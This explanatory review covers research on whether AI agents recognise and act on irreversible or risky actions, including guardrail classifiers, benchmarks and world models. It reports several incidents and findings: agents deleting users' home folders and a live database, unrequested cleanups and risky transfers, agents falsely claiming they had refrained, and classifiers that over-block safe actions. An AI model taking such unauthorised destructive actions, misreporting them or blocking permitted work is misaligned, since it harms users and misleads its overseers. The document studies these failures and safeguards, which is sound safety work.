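An earlier study asked models about reversibility itself. Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024), in *From Interaction to Impact*, held workshops where 12 experts worked out what consequences an action on a phone can have. The resulting scheme has five answers for reversibility:

- The user can undo the action in one step.
- Undoing it takes several steps.
- The user must undo it within a time limit, as when a messaging app allows two minutes to retract a message.
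- It depends on the stage, as with an order before and after shipping.
- Only outside help can undo it, as when customer service restores a deleted account.

The last category is broader than "irreversible" in the sense used here, because a restored account may be as good as new.

Fifteen participants then recorded sequences of actions in real apps, focusing on ones they would not want an AI agent to carry out by itself. The researchers added sequences from two existing datasets, mostly of people browsing and searching, bringing the total to about 1,400. Two annotators labelled each sequence and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed on the overall level of impact 95% of the time, but on reversibility only 55.5% of the time.

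The models' accuracy on reversibility ranged from 47% to 67%, depending on the model and the prompt. Ferret-UI, which Apple had trained on app interfaces, had the best result, while GPT-4 reached 55% at most. Some of the answers scored as wrong presumably matched an annotator's answer.

Zhang and colleagues also asked models to rate the overall level of impact of 209 of the participants' sequences. The levels corresponded to whether the annotators would let an agent proceed, want to confirm first, or insist on doing it themselves. GPT-4 had the best accuracy, 58%, when given screenshots, the full scheme, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. Without the scheme and examples, its accuracy fell to 26%. A model that always chose the middle level would have scored 49%.

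The models tended to exaggerate here too. GPT-4 rated clearing a calculator's already empty history as having significant impact. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may be overly sensitive to actions that delete or modify data, whatever the context.

### Action-level tests from 2026

Later tests use different kinds of actions and labels, so their scores can't be compared with WebGuard's to measure progress. They show that performance still depends heavily on the setting.

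*OSGuard* (2026) tests programs called guardrails, which check the actions proposed by agents that operate a computer through its screen. DeAction, a guardrail introduced with a different benchmark, labelled 58% of OSGuard's actions correctly. When it called an action unsafe, it was right 82% of the time, but it found only 21% of the unsafe actions. On a set of explicitly unsafe actions, its accuracy was 35.2%, compared with 57.1% for a Claude model instructed to act as a guardrail.

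*Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports false alarms for seven recent models, counted as the number of safe actions each one blocked out of 868 (one answer from GPT-5.5 was invalid). Six models blocked between about 1% and 7%. The seventh, Claude Haiku 4.5, blocked 28%, including 239 of the 321 actions that carried a certain surface marker and only 2 of the other 547. Claude Opus 4.8 blocked 12 of the marked actions and none of the others. The marked actions may have differed in other ways too, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that the marker caused the blocks.

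The best detection figures come from coding agents, where the proposed action is usually a text command. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier checks risky calls in place of the user. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected the agent's requests while working on coding tasks. One request in each session was a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and might be more careful with their own files.

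Coarse decisions are also easier to get right than fine ones. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) tests a checker that relies on fixed rules. On 300 scenarios, the checker chose the right verdict, such as "allow" or "block", 95.0% of the time, but the right one of five risk levels only 73.7% of the time. No language model made these decisions, so the gap shows that a checker can score lower on a risk scale even when it usually reaches the right verdict.

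### Stating where the boundary lies

If many errors come from unclear boundaries, spelling out the boundaries should help. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested this on 2,643 synthetic tool calls. Most of the models were "decision models", which read a description of a situation and return a probability for each question in a list, without writing any text.

The questions came from policy rules, such as whether a call permanently deletes data, overwrites a Git project's shared history or runs a destructive database command. Some cases were harmless lookalikes, such as a dry run that only lists what a command would delete, a move to the trash, or a note that quotes a deletion command. The main results cover 23 hazard rules and 1,108 calls that Beno had set aside for testing.

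Each model judged the calls twice, first with only a name and a one-sentence definition for each rule, then with examples and counterexamples added. Recall rose for all 23 models in this comparison, by between 5.5 and 26.1 percentage points, and the false positive rate fell for 21 of them.

Given only the definitions, the eight leading models had a recall of 85% to 90% and false-alarm rates of 1.2% to 2.7% per rule. But they interrupted 12% to 32% of harmless calls, because each call must pass every rule. If 23 rules each misfire independently on 1% of harmless calls, about 21% of those calls trigger at least one warning (1 − 0.99<sup>23</sup>). Adding examples raised the recall of the model Jev 1.14 from 89.3% to 98.2% and cut its interruptions from 77 to 12 of the 252 harmless calls.

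To test whether the examples helped merely by supplying strings to match, such as the names of dangerous commands, Beno replaced the names of commands, tools and paths in them with general descriptions. Recall for the ten strongest models changed by at most half a point, while six weaker models lost 2 to 10 points. The strong models could apparently already identify what the commands do, and needed the examples to show which effects each rule was meant to cover. However, general words such as "push" and "reset" remained in the text, so the models may still have relied partly on wording.

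Some of the gain may come from telling the model which convention the test uses, since the labels follow the full boundaries and the one-sentence definitions leave them out. This still helps a user who wants a particular policy enforced, but it's weaker evidence that examples improve a model's understanding of consequences.

GPT-6 wrote and labelled the cases, and Claude Opus 5.5 relabelled them without seeing the first labels. The two models agreed on 99.9% of labels, which shows that the written rules were clear enough for both to apply consistently. But people reviewed only the development cases before the tests. Beno's company, Agent Approve, is building a product that uses such checks.

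Examples improved recall for 22 of the 23 models on 320 calls from 16 newly written scenarios, raising Jev 1.14's recall from 84.6% to 95.6%. But examples couldn't make up for missing input. When Beno cut long calls off after the first 16 kilobytes, 19 of 21 models lost 9 to 39 points of recall, although this test included only 20 calls.

Cursor, which makes a coding agent, also encountered unclear boundaries. When its developers ran the same case through their classifier repeatedly, it sometimes allowed the action six times and blocked it four times. The usual cause was a policy or prompt that didn't specify what to do.

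### How common irreversible calls are in use

All these test sets contain a much higher share of risky actions than ordinary work does. Testing recall requires many risky examples, so 22% of WebGuard's actions are HIGH, and participants in the phone study looked for actions with consequences. Waghmare and Sufi class 21% of the tools in their registry as irreversible, but this doesn't show how often agents take irreversible actions, because agents call some tools more often than others.

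Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) estimates how often agents take irreversible actions in real use. The researchers had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through Anthropic's public API. About 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Claude could answer "not inferable" instead of guessing, and the researchers checked its classifications against internal data where they could. For privacy reasons, they could not inspect customers' calls, which leaves some doubt about the 0.8% figure. Even a low error rate matters when a category is this rare. Suppose only 0.4% of calls were irreversible, and Claude found all of them but also mislabelled 0.4% of the others. The measured share would be about 0.8%, and about half of those calls would be mislabelled. Missed cases would lower the figure.

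Claude also judged each call separately, with the context that came with it, and could not see what happened before or after in the customer's software. Some of the calls were probably simulations or safety tests with no real effect. Nearly half of all the calls came from software engineering, where agents make many small file edits, so an agent that handles customer email might have a much higher share of irreversible calls.

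### What rarity does to warnings

Suppose a classifier checks 10,000 calls, of which 80 (0.8%) are irreversible. Suppose also that it has a 5% false-alarm rate and 76% recall, the same recall the trained WebGuard model achieved on HIGH actions.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | 61 | 19 | 80 |
| Other | 496 | 9,424 | 9,920 |
| Total | 557 | 9,443 | 10,000 |

Only 61 of the 557 warnings, or about 11%, are correct. In general, if *π* is the share of risky calls, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-alarm rate, the share of correct warnings (the precision) is

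*πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)*.

This example combines figures from different settings. The 0.8% comes from tool calls that Claude labelled, and the 76% comes from a small model that judged actions on web pages. HIGH also isn't the same category as irreversible. The 5% is an assumption, though it lies within the range that most of the models in *Shortcut Sensitivity* showed on safe actions. So the calculation illustrates the effect of rarity but doesn't predict how a real system would perform.

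Accuracy does not show the problem. The classifier in the example is right on about 94.8% of the calls, while one that never flags anything would be right on about 99.2%. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) warns against relying on accuracy because correct answers on harmless cases can conceal many missed risks.

Lowering the false-alarm rate increases the share of warnings that are correct far more than raising recall does. Perfect recall would bring that share to only about 14%. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.6% for half the warnings to be correct at 76% recall.

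Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the deployed classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by employees and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier first runs a quick check that errs on the side of blocking. This check has an 8.5% false-alarm rate and misses 6.6% of dangerous actions. A slower second check then reconsiders whatever the first one flagged.

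If the same rates applied to the 10,000 calls in the example, the full system would produce about 66 correct warnings and 40 false ones, so 63% of its warnings would be right. The first check alone would produce 75 correct warnings and 843 false ones. Adding the second check removes about 95% of the false warnings but misses about eight more of the 80 irreversible calls. Anthropic's test included only 52 dangerous actions, so the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

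The classifier also recognizes danger better than that miss rate suggests. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it identified the risk but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it recognized that a command would overwrite a project's shared history, but treated the user's request to "clean up" a proposed change as consent.

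## Whether models predict what an action will change

A model can tell from a command's name that it deletes things and that deleting is risky. To predict what the command will do, the model also needs to know about the computer it will run on. For example, `rm -rf build` deletes the folder `build` and everything in it, without asking for confirmation or using the trash. As with `results_old.csv`, how much this matters depends on whether anyone can recover the contents.

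Predicting the result of a call takes four steps:

1. Work out the current state, such as which files exist, which have copies, and which database a program uses.
2. Resolve the arguments, which means finding out what each name in the call refers to. `build` refers to different folders depending on where the command runs.
3. Predict the next state, meaning what the operation will add, change or remove.
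4. Follow the delayed effects. A nightly backup, for instance, might replace the last good copy of a file with a damaged one.

In the planning notation, taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *a[s]*. A model that mistakes the state for *ŝ*, or resolves the arguments to a different action *â*, will predict *â[ŝ]* instead. Its prediction can then be wrong even if it knows exactly how deletion works.

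### The GPT-5.6 Sol deletions

In July 2026, soon after OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models, several people reported that the largest, GPT-5.6 Sol, had deleted their files while working in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) that OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" and found that the deletions mostly happened when users had given Codex full access to their computers. Codex was then running without the sandbox that limits what its commands can reach and without the automatic review that can reject high-risk actions. The model tried to override `$HOME` to define a temporary directory, then deleted `$HOME` by mistake.

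`$HOME` normally holds the location of the user's personal folder, and the shell (the program that runs commands) substitutes that location for `$HOME` before a command starts. Programmers sometimes set `$HOME` to an empty temporary folder so that a program under test can't change their real settings. Deleting that folder after the test is sensible because it is no longer needed.

The agent failed to resolve the argument correctly. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model misunderstood what `rm -rf` does, and deleting the temporary folder would have harmed no one. But either `$HOME` still referred to the real home folder, or the agent replaced it with the wrong path. The investor Matt Shumer reported the latter, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*. The main agent had delegated a review to a sub-agent, which expanded `$HOME` incorrectly and ran `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`.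 Shumer stopped the command after it had deleted most of the files in the folder.

Sottiaux's statement doesn't explain why the override gave no protection, but an override can fail in several ways. For example, the command `HOME=/tmp/work echo "$HOME"` prints the location of the real home folder because the shell fills in `$HOME` before it applies the temporary value. An override can also be lost between tool calls if the application starts a new shell for each call. In either case, an agent could discover the problem by printing the path before deleting anything.

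*OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) describes two other reports from the same week, which involved different mistakes. The developer Joey Kudish said that the model finished its task, then began a cleanup nobody had requested and passed a wrong or incomplete path to a sub-agent. The model again failed to resolve an argument, but it also acted without authorization. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, the model goes beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. Another developer, Bruno Lemos, lost the contents of a live database when the model ran "destructive integration tests" on it. Developers often run tests that empty a database, but on a copy made for the purpose, so the model was probably wrong about the current state.

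Claude Code has made similar errors. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a case from November 2025 in which the agent accidentally created a folder named `~` and later tried to remove it with `rm -rf ~`. The shell treats an unquoted `~` as shorthand for the home folder, so the command deleted the home folder. The agent knew that the unwanted folder existed and used its exact name, but did not account for how the shell reads that name. Willison (2025) records another case, in which the agent added `~/` to the end of a command that deleted three project folders.

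OpenAI updated Codex in August so that deletion commands check their target before they run, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which relies on a report in The Decoder. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* also mentions further safety training and an instruction not to reuse system variables such as `$HOME`. Checking the target directly addresses the step that failed. Training a model to be careful with valuable files may help less, because a model that mistakes the target for a temporary folder has no obvious reason to be careful.

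### Why errors in state-changing calls matter

Mistakes of this kind also cause ordinary tasks to fail. *SABER* (2025) analyses agents' runs on τ-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, and separates errors in state-changing actions from errors in read-only actions. Each additional deviation in a state-changing action lowered the odds of success by up to 92% in the airline tasks and up to 96% in the retail tasks, while deviations in read-only actions had little or no effect.

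Odds are the ratio of successes to failures. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has odds of 3 to 1. Cutting those odds by 92% leaves 0.24 to 1, which is a success rate of about 19%.

Part of this difference comes from the scoring. τ-bench compares the database at the end of a run with the intended one, so a wrong update usually fails the task, while an unnecessary lookup doesn't change the database. Still, the result suggests that an agent that can check only some of its predictions should check those about state-changing calls.

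### Early world models for web agents

A world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. In *Web Agents with World Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) argued that web agents needed one, giving the example of an agent that keeps buying the same non-refundable flight ticket. They found that models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were poor at predicting how a web page would respond to an action. So they trained a separate model to describe, in words, only what an action would change on the page, and the agent used these descriptions to choose among possible actions.

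In *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prompted a language model to describe what would happen if the agent clicked each of several buttons, and then to evaluate the imagined results. They did not use a separate model for the predictions. Their approach lets the agent compare options without trying them on a live website, where a purchase may be impossible to undo.

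Agents may not use a simulator well even when they have one. In a later study by Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), agents given a world model as a tool either rarely called it or misinterpreted its predictions, and forcing them to use it did not reliably help.

### What fine-tuned planners represent

In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) trained versions of the open model Gemma 2 9B to solve planning puzzles and looked for evidence of a world model inside the network. In one kind of puzzle, Blocksworld, the model has to build a given stack by moving one block at a time. It can pick up a block only if it isn't holding another and nothing is on top of that block. An action is valid if all such preconditions hold.

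For most versions, the training examples contained a goal, a starting state and a list of valid actions, but not the states in between. To continue a plan correctly, the model therefore had to keep track of where the blocks were. The researchers tested this in four steps:

1. They had the model write a complete plan and kept it only if every action was valid.
2. They cut the plan off at a random point.
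3. They added each possible next action in turn, including invalid ones.
4. They recorded the model's activations and the probability it gave to the added action.

They then trained linear probes on the activations to predict whether the action was valid and whether particular facts were true, such as whether one block was on another. The probes recovered action validity but only some of the facts. In some models, the output probabilities separated valid from invalid actions poorly even though the activations separated them well. Testing only a model's output can therefore underestimate what the network has encoded.

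Models also generally encoded the puzzle's rules better when their training plans covered a wide range of states, for instance through random moves. Plans from a solver contain only good moves towards a goal. But purely random moves often undo each other, and in one sample the median plan had only 80% as many distinct states as steps. So the researchers also trained models on random plans that never returned to an earlier state.

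These puzzles are much simpler than a real computer. The prompt lists every relevant fact about the starting state, each block has one unambiguous name, and nothing changes unless the planner acts. The experiment tests whether a model can track the current state and apply an action's rules to it, but not whether it would detect that `$HOME` refers to the wrong folder.

### Giving an agent predictions before it acts

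*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, from November 2026, tests whether predictions make agents safer in practice. The researchers compared three settings:

- **No Prediction.** The agent chooses its actions without outside help.
- **Prediction-Informed.** The agent can ask a world model about an action it is considering, and is free to ignore the answer.
- **Prediction-Constrained.** The world model checks each eligible action before it runs. If the predicted risk is too high, the program blocks the action and asks the agent for a revised one, which it checks in turn.

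By default, the same language model was both the agent and the world model. The agents worked in two simulated environments. HarnessAudit has digital office tasks with rules about which tools, records and information an agent may use, and IS-Bench has household tasks such as cleaning an electric fan. In the table, safety and completion are scores out of 100 on HarnessAudit, and safe success is the percentage of IS-Bench runs in which the agent completed the task and passed the safety checks. Each cell lists results for No Prediction, Prediction-Informed and Prediction-Constrained, in that order.

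| Model | Office safety | Office completion | Household safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

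Blocking risky actions raised all four models' safety scores in the office tasks, by 2.7 to 10.1 points. GLM and GPT-5.6 Terra completed noticeably less of their work as a result. In the household tasks, blocking helped only Gemini. Optional advice had no consistent effect in either environment.

Some of these differences are probably noise. GPT-5.6 Terra never consulted the world model in the household tasks, so forecasts can't explain why its safe success was 5.5 points lower in the Prediction-Informed setting than with No Prediction. The researchers also measured Qwen's office safety without predictions three times, as a baseline for three different world models, and got 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8. Optional advice changed Gemini's office safety by only 0.6 points, less than that 2-point spread, whereas the larger gains from blocking far exceed it.

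The agents with optional advice consulted the world model in only 25% to 47% of office runs. They usually changed their next action afterwards, but they switched from an unsafe action to a safe one in at most 20% of the recorded cases. Blocking also used 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as No Prediction per office task and 3.2 times as many per household task.

### How good the predictions were

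To test the predictions separately, the researchers gave seven models the beginning of a recorded run and the next proposed action. The models had to judge whether that action and later ones in the run would break a safety rule, up to the sixth action in the office tasks and the third in the household tasks. Suppose an agent inspects an internal report, drafts a public summary and then publishes a version that contains personal details. Only the third action breaks the rule, so a model asked about it while the agent is still inspecting the report has to predict two actions ahead.

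Models often had fairly high accuracy on the immediate action even when they missed many of the risky actions. This was particularly common in the household tasks when a model had only general safety advice, or rules from other tasks, instead of the rules for the current task. Some models with lower accuracy found more of the risks.

Several models' recall fell sharply when they judged actions further ahead, though their accuracy hardly changed. They also became worse at naming a rule that the action would break. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate the environments agents work in, was among the more stable when judging a later action without first writing out the steps in between.

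The drop depends on how well models predict the agent's later actions as well as how well they predict consequences. To judge the sixth action, a model must predict which five actions the agent will take after the first. If it predicted each one correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all five right only 59% of the time. It could correctly predict what publishing the report would do and still fail because it predicted that the agent would do something else. A fairer test of delayed effects would specify the later actions and have the model predict their effects.

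### Why correct predictions did not always make agents safer

The researchers next replaced the world model's forecast with an observed result, which they got by first running each checked action in a separate copy of the environment. They also tried flipping the forecasts, so that predictions of danger became predictions of safety and vice versa. The table gives office safety followed by completion for the three models in this experiment.

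| Source of the feedback | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| World model | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Trial run in a copy | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |
| Reversed forecast | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |

Trial runs raised Gemini's safety by 10 points compared with the world model's forecasts, without reducing the work it completed. Inaccurate predictions had apparently been limiting its safety. Qwen and GLM did not improve with the better information, so their remaining violations must have another cause.

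A trial run covers only the action under test and the safety rules that the program can check. It can reveal that a command deletes the home folder. But an action can pass and still leave the agent in a position where a later action causes harm. A copy of a company's database also can't show how a customer will react to an email.

The results with reversed forecasts show that a high safety score can be misleading. Most actions are harmless, so a program that blocks whatever looks safe will block nearly everything. Agents that do almost nothing break few rules, and Gemini got a perfect safety score while completing less than 5% of the work.

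The researchers also kept the world model's verdict but replaced its explanation with irrelevant text, such as a remark that the workspace contains several folders. Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the safety gains don't depend on the content of the predictions, but the predictions still had influence because the program kept the original verdict and could use it to block the action. The result is better evidence that explanations help an agent find an acceptable way to finish its task. The effect on safety also varied by model, since removing or replacing the explanation made Gemini less safe.

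In one recorded run, an agent prepared a compliance report and consulted the world model before filing it because it recognized that filing was irreversible. The forecast gave a risk of zero. Relying on that forecast, the agent filed the report, but the benchmark's evaluator recorded a violation of an access rule.

In another run, an agent in a simulated kitchen was about to pour water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The world model at first predicted the danger correctly, and the program blocked the action. The agent tried to switch off the strip, as advised, but the simulation didn't allow it, so the agent proposed pouring the water again. This time the world model's output included the fact that the strip was still on, but it put the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, partly because pouring was the core of the task. The program allowed the action, and the run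 failed its safety check.

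## Whether agents act on the risks they recognise

A language model will almost always say that `sudo rm -rf /*` is dangerous if asked, because the command deletes everything on a computer. The same model may still run a destructive command during a task. To measure how much the model's judgments and actions differ, researchers need to present the same situation both as a question and as a task.

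### Three tests from the same runs

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, did this with ToolEmu, a test environment in which a language model generates the outputs that real tools would return. They ran several agents on its 144 tasks, which involve risks such as privacy breaches and financial loss. Of the 934 resulting runs, a language model picked out 524 that contained a risky action. Removing near-duplicates and checking the rest by hand left 328. The researchers turned each of these runs into three tests:

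- **Knowledge.** The model reads an abstract summary of the situation and the action. In one, a user with a nearly full disk wants to free up space, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter. The model passes if it answers that this is risky.
- **Identification.** The model reads the run itself, including the user's request, the tool calls and their outputs. It passes if it answers that the run is risky.
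- **Execution.** The researchers cut the run off before any risky action and have the model continue as the agent. Another language model scores its next actions from 0 to 3, according to how likely and how severe the risks are. Only a 3, meaning completely safe, counts as a pass.

The table shows the share of tests that each model passed. The last two columns repeat the execution test with safeguards described below.

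| Model | Knowledge | Identification | Execution | Execution with safety prompt | Execution with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.5% | 77.1% | 25.6% | 50.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% | 53.6% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4 | 99.4% | 60.4% | 18.6% | 49.1% | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.4% | 82.0% | 8.5% | 26.8% | 71.6% |
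| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.7% | 85.1% | 7.6% | – | – |

A ninth model, DeepSeek-V2.5, scored 99.3%, 63.1% and 11.3% on the three tests. The models date from 2023 to January 2025, so these pass rates are a poor guide to how current agents behave. But the more capable models in this group did not have a smaller gap between identification and execution (the rank correlation between the gap and a measure of general ability was −0.06).

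The pass rates imply that the models often recognised the risk and continued unsafely in the same run, though they don't give the exact share. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called 88.4% of runs risky and continued unsafely in 81.7% of all runs, so it did both in at least 70.1% (88.4 + 81.7 − 100). For GPT-4, the minimum is 41.8%.

### Problems with the comparison

All 328 runs are risky, so a model that always answered "risky" would score 100% on both the knowledge test and the identification test. Without safe runs, the scores measure recall but not the false-alarm rate. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest open model in the study, beat GPT-4 on identification by 25 points. It may have been better at spotting danger, or it may have been more inclined to answer "risky".

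The abstract summaries also make the question easy. Anyone reading that the agent deleted files without checking them has already been told the mistake, whereas in the full run the model has to notice that a check is missing. Some of the drop from knowledge to identification therefore comes from the difficulty of finding the mistake, and doesn't show that the model failed to apply what it knew.

In the identification test, the model has the benefit of hindsight. It reads what the agent did and what the tools returned, whereas an agent in the execution test has to foresee the result. The execution test is also deliberately hard, since every case starts from a situation in which some agent had already gone wrong, and a score of 2 out of 3 is a fail. A pass rate of 5% to 26% on these cases doesn't mean that the agents acted safely only that often in ordinary work.

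These problems make the size of the gap uncertain, but probably don't explain all of it. The best evidence is that DeepSeek-R1's pass rate rose from 15.6% to 69.2% with the safety prompt, which gave the agent general safety guidelines but no new facts about the case. The model could evidently act safely in many of these situations, but didn't when told only to complete the task.

### Checking an action before it runs

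Tang and colleagues also added a verifier, the same model as the agent but with a different prompt. It reads the run so far and the proposed action, and checks for risky tool calls that the user hasn't confirmed. If it finds one, it writes a critique and the agent proposes another action.

The full version first restates the run in general terms, because the models had done better on abstract summaries. In one example, an agent was about to share a user's financial data. The verifier that read the original run objected to the date range, while the one that read the restatement objected to the more serious problem of sending sensitive information without consent.

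The average pass rate on the execution test, across the seven models with results for all three versions in the table, was 14% with plain instructions, 46% with the safety prompt and 70% with the verifier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's helpfulness score, also out of 3, rose from 0.99 with plain instructions to 1.52 with the safety prompt and 1.45 with the verifier, so the agents weren't simply refusing to work. For GPT-4o-mini, a single round of critique brought most of the gain.

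It's less clear how much the restatement contributed. The main comparison between verifiers with and without it used only GPT-4o-mini, for which the restatement improved both safety and helpfulness. The test also had no harmless tasks on which to count false alarms, so an agent that asked permission for everything would do well.

### Pairs of tasks with and without a reason to stop

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes the safe cases that Tang and colleagues' tests lack. The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The two tasks in a pair differ only in one detail of the request, one fact in the environment or one available tool. The agent should go ahead in one task and refuse or ask for clarification in the other. The benchmark covers eight kinds of reason to stop, including a missing detail, contradictory instructions, high stakes and a danger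 that emerges during the run.

The main score, paired accuracy, counts only pairs in which the agent handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0. One that ignores the content and acts with probability *p* gets both right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%.

The mean for 17 models was 45.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro (59.5%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (59.4%) did best, in different ways:

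| | Acted when it should | Stopped when it should |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% |

Opus 4.7 was the only model better at stopping than at acting. Being able to do a task did not help a model recognize when to leave it alone. Success on one task in a pair had a slightly negative correlation with success on the other (−0.10 on average).

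About half of the pairs contain requests to change the environment, such as by sending an email or deleting a file, and the rest contain only requests for information. Models that took consequences into account would probably stop more often when a mistake would change something. When they should have stopped, however, they refused or asked in 63.0% of the state-changing tasks and 62.0% of the informational ones. Models did worse than average on high-stakes requests, with a mean paired accuracy of about 36%.

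Liu and colleagues conclude that models don't treat a change of state as a reason for extra caution. This is indirect evidence about reversibility, because the two groups of tasks differ in other ways and many state-changing actions, such as creating a file, are easy to undo.

### Choosing to stop and failing to act

An agent that does no damage has not necessarily decided against it. Liu and colleagues therefore recorded separately whether the agent made the call it should have withheld and whether its final message said that it was stopping. For tasks that ask only for information, where no such call exists, they relied on the message. The runs in which the agent should have stopped came out as follows:

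- In 59.9%, the agent held back and said so.
- In 17.8%, it held back but gave no sign of having decided to. For Kimi K2.5 the figure was 37.6%.
- In 19.7%, it went ahead without objecting.
- In 2.6%, or 115 runs, it went ahead and then claimed to have refrained.

The silent cases are ambiguous, since an agent may have been cautious or may have failed to finish. In other runs the environment prevented the harm. GPT-5.1, GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek V4 Pro each called a bank transfer tool to send $5,000,000, and the transfer failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money. Liu and colleagues call this "accidental safety". AgentAbstain scores these runs as failures because it checks for the call itself, whereas a benchmark that compared account balances before and after would have scored them as safe.

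Some agents recognized the problem too late. Seven models cancelled a flight and only then pointed out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a required verification tool was missing but made a $500 transfer anyway, which is closer to the gap that Tang and colleagues describe.

In tasks where the reason to stop emerged during the run, 74% of the agents that failed had already received that reason in a tool's output. They didn't lack the information, but they may not have registered what it implied. The $500 transfers are stronger evidence that agents fail to act on risks they recognise, because those agents had mentioned the problem themselves.

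Language models wrote the benchmark's environments and tasks, although three people each judged 94% to 98% of a sample of 100 pairs to be well designed. Each tested model attempted each task only once.

### Harmless requests

The tasks in AgentAbstain have something wrong with them, but an agent can also cause damage on a sound task by doing more than the user asked. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, tested for this with 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. They call an action overeager if the user hasn't authorized it and it either changes something or reads sensitive data.

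In one scenario, much like the `results_old.csv` example, a user asks for a quick tidy-up of a folder containing two junk files, two project files and `.env.old`. Despite its name, `.env.old` holds the only copy of the login details for a live system. In the researchers' illustration, three of four coding agents deleted it.

They first checked whether the wording of the request affected the results. They wrote two versions of each of 76 scenarios, identical except that one included a paragraph setting out what the user had consented to. The table shows how often Claude Code did something overeager when running each of three models.

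| Model in Claude Code | With the consent paragraph | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The files were equally valuable in both versions, so much of the agents' restraint came from reading the rules rather than working out what was at stake. The effect may be smaller in general, since the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 points to 2.6 when the researchers also varied several other features of the scenarios.

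The program around the model made an even larger difference. On the 500 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, 10.4% in Gemini CLI, 5.4% in Codex CLI and 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source agent that is set up to ask before it continues. Whatever Sonnet 4.6 had learned about deleting files was the same in all four programs, so a model's knowledge of risk only weakly predicts what an agent built on it will do.

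Asking didn't noticeably reduce how much work the agents completed. Averaged over the three models, OpenHands completed 74.8% of tasks and Claude Code 69.9%, though the OpenHands figures exclude runs that timed out. The Claude Code results also don't apply to its auto mode, because the researchers switched off such permission checks for the tests.

The rates are probably somewhat too high. Qu and colleagues used fixed rules to detect overeager actions, and a reviewer rechecked 50 of the runs. Of these, the rules had caught every overeager run, but the reviewer judged 24% of the flagged runs acceptable. All of these false alarms came from one type of scenario.

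### An audit of 16,511 commands

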